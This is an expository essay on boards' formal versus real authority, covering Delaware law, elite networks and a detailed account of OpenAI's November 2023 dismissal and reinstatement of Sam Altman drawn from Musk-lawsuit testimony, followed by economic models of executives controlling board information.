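# Personal Networks and Board Authority in Technology Governance Crises

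## Legal power and actual power over a company

A board of directors has the legal right to run a company. In practice, directors meet a few times a year and leave daily business to a chief executive, while keeping the power to appoint or dismiss that person and to approve the largest decisions. Most dismissals pass quietly, but in a handful of disputes at technology companies, investors, senior staff and outside advisers with no vote on the board organised within hours or days, and the directors gave way. In the best-known case, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Chris Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

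*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A board can have the first without the second. Statutes, charters, bylaws and contracts can confer formal authority, but real authority belongs to whoever settles the matter, with or without the right to. In the paper's example of a company, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

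### What directors may do, and for whom

Companies in the United States can choose the state in which they incorporate, and many large ones choose Delaware. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business, or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter (the founding document it files with the state) provides otherwise. Every other state has an equivalent rule, according to the teaching text Open Casebook. By default, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present can decide, so on a board of six, four can hold a meeting and three of those four can bind the company. Directors can meet by telephone, and they need unanimous consent only to act without a meeting.

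Section 142 lets the bylaws or the board determine how officers are chosen and how long they serve. *Functions And Powers Of Directors* describes the traditional pattern, in which the board appoints the chief executive, sets policy and oversees the officers' work. A dismissed chief executive may be owed money under a contract but seldom has a contractual right to return to the job.

Shareholders elect the directors and vote on fundamental changes such as a merger or a new charter. The holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove any director, with or without a reason, but shareholders cannot instruct the board on daily business. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, calls it a "cardinal precept" of Delaware law that directors manage the company, although the stockholders' money is at risk. A board may therefore refuse a request from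 the holders of most of the company's shares, whose remedy is to elect a different board.

Directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide. Loyalty means putting the company's interests before their own, and care means informing themselves properly before they decide. Courts defer to the business judgment of directors who do both, so a board that dismisses a chief executive after a proper inquiry faces little risk in court. Section 141 also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Part-time directors can hardly avoid relying on such reports, but a board judging its chief executive may then depend on material that the chief executive's own staff prepared.

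### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and founder control

A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect, sue or remove its directors. The directors owe their duties to the organisation and its stated purpose, and a state attorney general ordinarily enforces those duties. In a Delaware nonstock corporation (one without shares, the usual form for a nonprofit), members take the place of stockholders unless the charter provides otherwise. Many nonprofits have no members apart from the directors, who then choose their own successors. If such a nonprofit controls a for-profit company, investors can have billions of dollars at stake but no vote on who sits on the nonprofit's board. This gives the board unusual legal freedom, but it also leaves the directors without an electorate to support them in a dispute.

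A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, they must also weigh the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This duty is hard to enforce. Directors meet it with any informed, disinterested decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. The intended beneficiaries have no claim against the directors. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

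On 29 July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, issued its first written ruling on how these duties apply to a change of control. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, arose from a financing deal that the board of the lender MPower Financing had approved, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such obligation, as the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) reports. The court alluded to the possibility of stricter review but applied the statute's lenient test, according to the Harvard Law School Forum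 on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). The ruling protects directors who turn down money for the sake of a mission, and by the same reasoning it should protect directors who take the money, provided that they were informed and had no conflict of interest.

When a founder holds most of the votes, the board can dismiss the founder as chief executive, but the founder, as a stockholder, can then dismiss the board. Founders often get this majority through a class of shares with extra votes, perhaps ten per share, which lets someone with a small part of the capital outvote everyone else. A charter can limit this power by giving another class of shares the right to elect certain directors, because under section 141 only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic, the maker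 of the Claude models, has a structure of this general kind. Stokel-Walker reports that its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a separate trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

### Why a lawful order may fail

None of these rules guarantees that anyone will follow the board's decisions. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that a person can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. His concept of authority is narrower because it requires a command, a group that will probably obey it, and some minimum of voluntary submission, which normally includes a belief that the command is legitimate.

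Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority as legitimate. Under legal authority, people obey impersonal rules, and they obey an office-holder only within the limits of the office. Traditional authority rests on long custom and personal loyalty to a chief. Charismatic authority comes from devotion to an individual whom followers regard as exceptional. Weber warned that real cases are seldom pure. A celebrated founder who is chief executive has legal authority from the title, and may also have considerable charismatic authority from the staff's belief in the founder. A board that removes the founder from the post cannot transfer that devotion to a successor.

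Weber also observed that controlling many people normally requires a staff that will reliably carry out the leader's policy. Boards rarely have one. To dismiss a chief executive, directors would rely on lawyers, finance officers and a press office that normally report to that executive.

Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that whether an order has authority depends on the person who receives it, not the person who gives it. In his view, an order has authority only if its recipients understand it, can carry it out, believe it is consistent with the organisation's purpose and find it compatible with their own interests as a whole. Walsh and Brady (2019), in *Chester Barnard revisited*, quote his remark that it is surprising "how generally orders are disobeyed" even in the best organisations.

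Companies still function, and Barnard explained this partly by a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that people follow without asking whether they should. The zone is wide when a job's rewards far exceed its burdens and narrow when people have little reason to stay. Staff would follow an instruction to use a new expenses system without question, but they may question an instruction to work under an unfamiliar chief executive when the change may wipe out the value of their shares and a rival is offering jobs.

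Critics have objected that Barnard gave subordinates too much credit and overlooked how often leaders compel them. Barnard himself said in later interviews, which Walsh and Brady draw on, that the book's great weakness was its emphasis on authority over responsibility, by which he meant the moral commitments that lead people to do what they have undertaken to do. The book also has little on the dealings between executives and boards, so applying it to a dismissal extends Barnard's theory. This is fair for companies whose staff can easily find other work, since Barnard noted that an employee, unlike a soldier, can reject all authority by quitting.

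Aghion and Tirole offer a different explanation of real authority, based on information. A superior who could overrule a subordinate will often choose not to when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. Their main model does not include resignation. A full account of boardroom reversals must consider both the superior's lack of information and the possibility that the subordinate will leave.

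### Informal elite networks

A company can replace one engineer who refuses an order, but it cannot replace most of its engineers within a week when they refuse together and its largest investor backs them. Acting together that quickly is far easier for people who already know one another.

An informal elite network is a group of investors, executives, advisers and officials who know one another, have done deals together or have shared careers, and who can act together without holding any office that entitles them to. It might include a venture capitalist who funded the chief executive's previous company, a lawyer who has advised both of them, and a former colleague who now works in government. In Weber's terms, such people have power without authority. His example was a bank strong enough to force other banks into a cartel, which can dictate terms even though the other banks have no duty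 to obey it.

A network of this kind resembles a lobby, a faction, a conspiracy or a shareholder vote in some ways. A lobby organises around a standing interest and presses public officials for laws or contracts. A faction operates inside a body and has votes there, like three directors on a board of six who want to remove the chief executive. A conspiracy requires a secret agreement, usually to do something unlawful or harmful, whereas the members of a network may act in public, without a common plan, and in the sincere belief that they are rescuing the company. Shareholders exercise formal authority when they vote, under rules on who may vote and how the company counts the result. The same person can do several of these things in one weekend. For example, an investor may use a legal right to vote to replace a director and also telephone that director to urge a change of mind, relying on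 acquaintance and on what the director fears the investor might do next.

*The Power Elite* (1956), by the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, is the best-known account of such ties. Mills argued that the people at the top of the large corporations, the federal executive and the military had come to hold national power in the United States. They met socially and in business, and took one another into account when they made decisions. Mills wrote that their power came from their positions, and that the hundred most powerful Americans would be powerless without their institutions.

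Mills wrote that the elite was often in tension and came together only at certain points and on certain occasions of "crisis". He did not think its members were hiding the truth about their power, since many were unsure how much they had. The sociologist Alan Wolfe later objected that global capitalism now has less need of alliances with national elites and that the military's share of the economy has shrunk, according to Dandaneau's *The Power Elite at 50* (2006). His objection counts against the idea of a single group at the head of a country, but much less against the narrower observation that well-placed people who are usually rivals will unite when something threatens them all.

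The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in a 1985 article, "Economic Action and Social Structure", that economic action is embedded in personal relations. He thought economists tended to treat people as isolated calculators, while many sociologists treated them as followers of social rules they had absorbed. In his view, both left out the relationships through which people learn whom to trust. For example, a manager deals with a supplier because they have done business for years, and their acquaintance may matter more than the contract. Granovetter also argued that economists overrated the power of command inside firms. He recognized that trust creates the opportunity for fraud, and that people who trust one another can commit it on a larger scale. His argument implies that directors judging a chief executive, and investors judging a board, will draw on relationships that are not set out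 in any charter.

### High stakes and unusual overseers

An overseer is a board, trust, foundation or committee with formal authority over a company's leaders or its release decisions. Its disputes with those leaders become high-stakes when a mistake would be damaging and hard to undo and there is little time to avoid one. The overseer must then compare what it expects to lose by keeping to its decision, such as staff, funding or the company itself, with what it expects to lose by reversing it, including the credibility of its later decisions. Time pressure favours the executives, since Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, because the superior has no time to investigate.

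At AI laboratories, the possible losses extend beyond the company. Their founders said early on that the technology might do great harm as well as good, and that a company answering only to investors might release a system it should hold back. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital, it left the nonprofit's board in control. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation and added a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. Both structures were meant to give someone the right to refuse a profitable course of action.

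Such designs rely heavily on a few people. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that selecting Anthropic's trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Overseers with no financial stake have one less reason to give in, but those who have one, including staff who own shares, may then unite against them.

An overseer can come under pressure in four ways. Control of information operates earliest, since executives control much of what directors know and can shape a decision before anyone makes it. Personal ties affect whom directors believe and how willing they are to act against a friend. An exit threat is a declaration that people or organisations will withdraw labour, money, computing power or business unless the overseer reverses its decision, which makes the decision harder to stand by. Political leaders can also intervene, with a private call or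 a public statement, and a company that depends on government contracts, export licences or regulators' goodwill will find them hard to ignore.

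## OpenAI in November 2023, from dismissal to new board

OpenAI's directors had more formal authority over their chief executive than most boards have, because investors in the for-profit subsidiary had no vote on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. When the board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, no investor or employee had the legal right to overrule it.

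Most of the detailed evidence about the next five days comes from a lawsuit over a different question. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in early 2018, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had turned a charity he had funded into a business that enriched insiders. Lawyers questioned most of the main participants under oath in 2025, and a jury heard the case in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The exhibits include text messages sent during the crisis, which are a better guide to the order of events than the participants' memories two years later. But GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents, noted that they were a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

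### The dismissal

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked for OpenAI. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had thought it unfeasible until several directors left the board in quick succession.

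Toner testified that the process began in part when Sutskever confided his concerns about Altman (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). At the outside directors' request, Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memorandum accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". On 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). The vote was four to none, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered the trial.

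The directors told Murati that night, which left her less than 24 hours to prepare. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. The directors told Altman at noon, Pacific time, and immediately published their announcement, in which they wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. The company held an all-hands meeting at 2 p.m.

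The directors also removed Brockman from the board, although they expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too.

According to Courthouse News, Nadella told the jury that he had no prior knowledge of the dismissal and that someone on the board should have contacted him, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". Murati's call did give him a few minutes' warning, but that was too late for him to influence the decision. Toner supported his main point, testifying that the board had sought no input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer, according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. The directors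 also had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or looked at their personnel files.

Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed, and he blamed the board's inexperience. He was the only director in the group who worked with the staff every day, but he seriously misjudged their reaction to Altman's removal, not expecting them to feel strongly either way.

### Altman's allies

Altman was in contact with the directors again by the next morning. Nadella texted him at 7.42 a.m. on Saturday 18 November, less than 20 hours after the dismissal, and Altman replied that he was on a call with the board. Nadella asked him to ring afterwards and said he had an idea.

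At 8.25 that evening, Nadella forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and most senior lawyer. Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them in Washington State as soon as the office opened on Monday. It would then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed". Nadella later confirmed an internal estimate that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion.

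Nadella has explained his motives consistently. At the trial he said he had become very concerned when departing staff began to talk about founding a new company. In his deposition he said that hiring them was not his preference, but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors. He was also trying to reassure customers whose products depended on OpenAI's models. Musk's lawyers presented the same conduct as an investor taking control of a charity. Lopatto (2026), in The Verge's live coverage, found it strange to treat as improper an attempt to stabilise a collapsing partner.

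Altman's other allies had no contract with OpenAI to protect. Ron Conway, a veteran Silicon Valley investor, publicly called the dismissal a "board coup" on the day it happened and compared it with Apple's treatment of Steve Jobs in 1985. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, declared full support for Altman and Brockman and, according to press accounts, advised Altman over the weekend. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm had invested in OpenAI, said he wanted Altman back but would support whatever Altman did next. According to press reports at the time, Thrive Capital, the venture firm leading a planned purchase of staff shares, was among the investors who pressed for Altman's return.

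These allies formed an informal elite network, but it is hard to judge how much they influenced the directors because the evidence about them is mostly public posts and anonymous press accounts. Microsoft's executives, by contrast, left dated messages and testified under oath.

Altman and Brockman were also trying to win over the staff. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that the two men were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

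The directors also faced pressure in person. Sutskever described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives said that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission, a position she has defended publicly. According to Fortune (2023), she also said a lawyer had told her that the dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned immediately. This advice was open to challenge because a subsidiary's survival is only a means to a nonprofit's purpose.

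### The contact with Anthropic

During the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, the rival led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Sutskever gave the most detailed account, testifying that on Saturday or Sunday Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach.

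The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. According to Sutskever, the people from Anthropic were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the discussions ended almost at once. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

Toner disputed this when the transcript became public. She wrote on social media that she had not made the call happen and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support, according to Marketing AI Institute, a training company that publishes a blog on AI. In her own deposition, which the jury saw in May 2026, she said the board had discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei OpenAI's chief executive, and she called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", Field and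 Lopatto report.

Toner and Sutskever both accept that the directors considered a merger, but they disagree about who arranged the call and how warmly the board received the proposal. Toner's denial is stronger evidence about who arranged the call, because Sutskever admitted that he did not know who had made the first approach. The board's enthusiasm is harder to settle, because a director can explore an option in an emergency without supporting it, and a colleague who hates the idea may mistake that for support.

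Sutskever could not say what the practical obstacles were, but Microsoft was probably one. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 gave investors in the for-profit arm the right to approve certain major decisions, including any merger, and Microsoft had invested a large enough share to have an effective veto. It had no comparable right over the choice of a chief executive.

### Two interim chief executives

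The board needed an interim chief executive who would defend its decision to the staff. Murati had given Sutskever much of the material for his memorandum, but according to Toner she was unwilling to serve unless the directors could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself by telling her team that her conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. Field reports that, in Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realise that her choice could determine the outcome.

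Murati described her part differently in her deposition. She stood by her criticisms of Altman but said that they were "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to lead more clearly. On this account, she had complained about her manager without asking anyone to dismiss him. The two versions differ over what she owed the board, but in both she did not publicly support its decision.

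On Sunday 19 November the directors said in a statement that they stood firmly by the dismissal. Murati told Nadella by text that she would not sign it. She had also decided to rehire Altman and told him that D'Angelo knew this, though only the board could reinstate him as CEO.

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. Later Altman asked how the directors' meeting was going. "Directionally very bad," Murati replied. She said the directors were convinced he had to leave and wanted a new chief executive that night. Altman asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

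The messages don't make clear whether the board had wavered. Altman had spoken to the directors himself, but he had a strong motive to interpret their willingness to negotiate as a wish for his return. Murati was relaying what they had just told her. D'Angelo's efforts suggest that some directors were exploring terms with Altman while the board searched for a replacement, in which case the two reports could both be true.

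That Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Field dates the exchange between Altman and Murati about the meeting to around 2.30 on Monday morning, which is hard to reconcile with a decision on Sunday. The times in the exhibit are probably in Coordinated Universal Time, which would put the exchange at about 6.30 on Sunday evening in California.

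That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Two days later, Altman wrote that he had decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) republished his message.

On Monday 20 November the board lost the support of Sutskever, one of the four directors who had decided to dismiss Altman. He signed the letter in which employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft. Murati was the first to sign it, and more than 750 people eventually did. Early that morning she told Scott that they were close to getting the board to resign, and said she was confident because Sutskever had signed.

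Each time Sutskever has explained his reversal, he has said he thought that OpenAI "would be destroyed". At the trial he called it "a Hail Mary". He also had a large financial interest in the company's survival. A text message from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, implies that Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion, according to *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had not been concerned about losing them.

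The remaining three directors could still have outvoted him. Murati had told Altman on Sunday that the directors did not "care if everyone quits", but Toner's later testimony contradicts this, at least for the days that followed. According to California Insider, she said Microsoft's offer to employ the whole staff had "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

### Choosing the new board

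By Tuesday 21 November the talks had moved on to who would oversee Altman if he returned. The sitting directors still had formal authority over this, since only they could elect their successors. Altman had no vote, but he could refuse to come back. Shear was talking to the remaining directors, and Altman was sending updates to Nadella and Scott and asking what they thought of possible candidates.

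The court first released this exchange with the names of the rejected candidates blacked out. GeekWire published most of the names in May 2026, after a fuller version entered evidence through Nadella's testimony. Altman began the day with a plan for a five-member board that included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. He asked whether another person would be acceptable to Microsoft, and Nadella answered "No". Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. The order of the messages suggests that she was also the person Altman had asked about.

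Microsoft's executives then made suggestions of their own:

- Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, a former chief executive of Xerox.
- Smith proposed Anne Sweeney, a former Disney executive, and Leslie Kilgore, a former marketing chief at Netflix.
- Scott listed six others, among them Jeff Weiner, the former chief executive of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He also suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's links to Amazon.

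The unredacted messages do not quite support Lopatto's report from the courtroom that Microsoft "put forward 14 names". GeekWire's account of the messages mentions 14 people besides the three who obtained seats, but these include Greene, whom Microsoft opposed; Scott, who offered himself as a joke; and Gordon, whom Nadella ruled out. That leaves at most 11 people whom Microsoft's executives seriously suggested and did not then reject. The number may be lower, since it is unclear who first mentioned Belinda Johnson, a former chief operating officer of Airbnb. None of the 11 joined the first board, though Desmond-Hellmann joined the following year.

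By evening Altman was proposing a smaller board of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal. Smith objected to Summers, whom he considered clever "but so mercurial" and too risky a person for Altman's future to depend on. Altman replied that he disliked the arrangement but would accept it to save the company. He asked whether Microsoft could accept it too, and Nadella asked for Summers's telephone number.

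The times of these last messages are uncertain, because GeekWire's chronology places one marked 2.38 p.m. after the evening's discussion. The agreement was public by 10.15 that night, when Microsoft updated its website with statements from Altman and Nadella. It was already 22 November on the East Coast, so accounts differ on the date.

Altman's messages do not establish who first thought of Taylor or Summers for the three-person board, because they record only one side of the negotiation. McCauley testified that Altman had recommended Taylor in the months before the crisis, when the board was trying to expand, and that D'Angelo had interviewed him. She recalled that Taylor himself had brought up having known Altman for a very long time. According to Heath, she doubted that Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially. She knew less about Summers.

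The outgoing directors got some of what they wanted. D'Angelo kept his seat, neither Altman nor Brockman immediately regained a board seat, and there would be an inquiry. Toner and McCauley resigned, while Sutskever left the board but remained at the company until May 2024. Brockman returned as president.

#### Whether Microsoft had a veto

Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views, GeekWire reports. He said the board could have ignored those views, and legally he was right. He also acknowledged objecting to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. A competitor's former executive might have been a good director of a charity, so the objection protected Microsoft's interests and had little to do with OpenAI's mission.

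GeekWire called Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto". Judging by the messages, the description fits Greene's case, since Microsoft objected to her and she did not join the board. It fits Summers's case less well because he joined despite Smith's objection. Microsoft's influence depended on Altman's willingness to consult it and on how much he wanted a candidate. Microsoft had real authority over part of the decision because Altman needed it as an alternative employer and as OpenAI's main supplier of computing power.

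The process also changed the kind of director the board sought. Before the crisis, the directors had considered the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra for a vacant seat. Toner testified that Altman had generally preferred people with experience of commercial start-ups, and that he contributed significantly to a deadlock. None of the people Nadella suggested in November had a background in safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough "maturity" to make sure OpenAI did not "blow up". Rosie Campbell, who then worked on policy and safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors' lack of comparable safety experience concerned her.

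#### Microsoft's observer

The three directors' first task was to appoint a larger board. On 22 November, Fortune (2023) repeated a report by The Verge that both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats on it, although Nadella has said that Microsoft did not want one. In a compromise announced on 29 November, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer, who can normally attend meetings and see the board's papers. Microsoft had learned of Altman's dismissal only 15 minutes in advance, and having an observer made a similar surprise much less likely.

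Microsoft gave up its observer role on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the two companies' relationship. According to *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings* (Meyer, 2024), Apple did not take up a similar role that it had reportedly been about to receive.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the promised inquiry as a special committee of the board and hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm examined the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. It interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

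OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale had found a breakdown of trust between the previous board and the two men. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had believed that the dismissal would ease management problems and had not expected it to destabilise OpenAI. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

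The later testimony supports these criticisms of the process. Toner confirmed that the board had not heard Altman's side, and Sutskever admitted that he had not foreseen the staff's reaction. But the review did not find that the dismissal was unlawful or that Altman had been candid. Both Altman's supporters and his critics could cite the review, because a decision can fall within a board's discretion without being the only reasonable one.

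According to OpenAI's summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, a finding that is harder to reconcile with the testimony. McCauley agreed under oath that six incidents had contributed to the decision, and three of them concerned safety reviews that Altman had allegedly misrepresented or that OpenAI had skipped. The directors may have worried about Altman's honesty regarding the reviews without thinking that the products were dangerous. WilmerHale may have drawn this distinction, but OpenAI published only a short summary, without the evidence or reasoning.

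The inquiry was also awkward because Taylor was reviewing the dismissal of a man who had recommended him for the board. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but he felt too far removed from the inquiry to vouch for its integrity. Few former employees could add to the public account. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose their vested shares if they broke an agreement not to criticise the company (Fortune, 2024).

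When OpenAI published the summary, it also announced that Altman was rejoining the board. Three new directors joined with him: Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Corporation of America; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Less than four months after the settlement had kept him off the board, Altman again shared responsibility for overseeing his own work as chief executive.

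The board had ten members by February 2025, when Musk's lawyer, Toberoff (2025), wrote to them with an offer to buy the nonprofit's assets. The new members were Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor. Simo later left the board to become an executive at OpenAI. Summers resigned in November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo was still on the board in May 2026. By then, a restructuring had reduced the nonprofit to a minority shareholder in the business.

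### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

On 18 May 2026 the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, four years after his last contribution to OpenAI, and did not decide whether his accusations were true. The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Fortune (2026) reports that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the finding. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS.

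If Musk had filed his claims in time, the court would have considered whether OpenAI's founders had misused his donations and broken promises to him, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Whether the board was right to dismiss Altman was a side issue. Musk's lawyers used the dismissal mainly to attack Altman's honesty and to argue that Microsoft had too much influence. Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", but Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had said under oath that he misled people. The court did not decide who was right.

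## How executives control what a board knows

The former directors who testified against Altman complained mainly about the information they received from him. They had the legal right to dismiss him, but they relied on him for much of what they knew about OpenAI. Tasha McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a Californian news site. An executive can benefit from this dependence without lying. In economic models, knowing more than the board is enough to give an executive control of most decisions, and an executive may tell the board less if it supervises more strictly.

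### How information becomes authority

Aghion and Tirole model a principal who has the right to choose a project and an agent who investigates the options. One of their examples is a board and its managers. All the projects look alike at first, and some would do so much damage that nobody would choose one blindly. The board has probability E of learning what each project would bring, and the executive has probability e. Each can improve the odds by working harder, but each further improvement takes more effort.

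A board that learns the facts picks the project it prefers and can ignore the executive. If only the executive learns them, the executive recommends their own favourite and the board approves it, because the proposal is probably better than doing nothing and the directors have no grounds for choosing another. If neither side learns them, no project goes ahead.

The executive's choice therefore prevails when the board fails to learn the facts and the executive learns them, which has probability (1 − E)e. Suppose a part-time board learns the facts with probability E = 0.2 and a full-time executive with probability e = 0.9. The board makes its own choice in 20% of cases, the executive's choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and nobody proposes anything in the remaining 8%. The executive thus has real authority over most decisions, even though the board has all the formal authority.

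How much the board loses depends on how far the two sides' interests agree. Let B be the value to the board of its own favourite project, and α the fraction of B that it can expect from the executive's favourite. Before deducting the cost of its inquiries, the board can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB. With the same E and e, the directors approve just as many proposals whether α is 0.9 or 0.5, but the board can expect about 0.85B in the first case and only 0.56B in the second.

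Agreement also gives the board less reason to investigate. A small increase in E is worth (1 − αe)B per unit, because the board gets its own preferred option but loses what it would have gained by approving the executive's. With e = 0.9, that is 0.19B when α is 0.9 and 0.55B when α is 0.5, so the more trusting board has about a third as much to gain from investigating. In the model the board knows α, so its trust is justified. Real directors have to estimate α, often from the executive's own reports, so an executive who hides disagreements also weakens their motive to look for them.

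The executive's willingness to share information depends on a similar comparison. Let b be the executive's benefit from his or her favourite project, and β the fraction of b the executive can expect when the board chooses. A better-informed board changes the executive's expected benefit by (β − e)b for each unit of E. When e is 0.9, the executive gains from informing the board only if β is above 0.9, so the two sides must want almost the same thing.

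Aghion and Tirole point out that directors who wait for the annual report to get involved usually have to approve it. They suggest that an executive with an unwelcome project might benefit from proposing it late, although a late proposal could make the board suspicious. When there are several principals, each may leave the investigating to the others.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an executive puts less effort into finding good projects if the board is likely to overrule them. This is a concern when directors are choosing between business plans and nobody knows beforehand which is the wrong one. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with embezzlement and tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct and closer checking improves behaviour. Skipping a required safety review is closer to those cases, so directors who check whether a review took place need not worry much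 about discouraging initiative.

### Why a tougher board may hear less

The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira studied chief executives' decisions to share information with their boards in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. Telling directors about a problem gets the chief executive better advice, but it also helps the directors intervene. Because independent directors monitor more strictly, the chief executive has more to lose by informing them.

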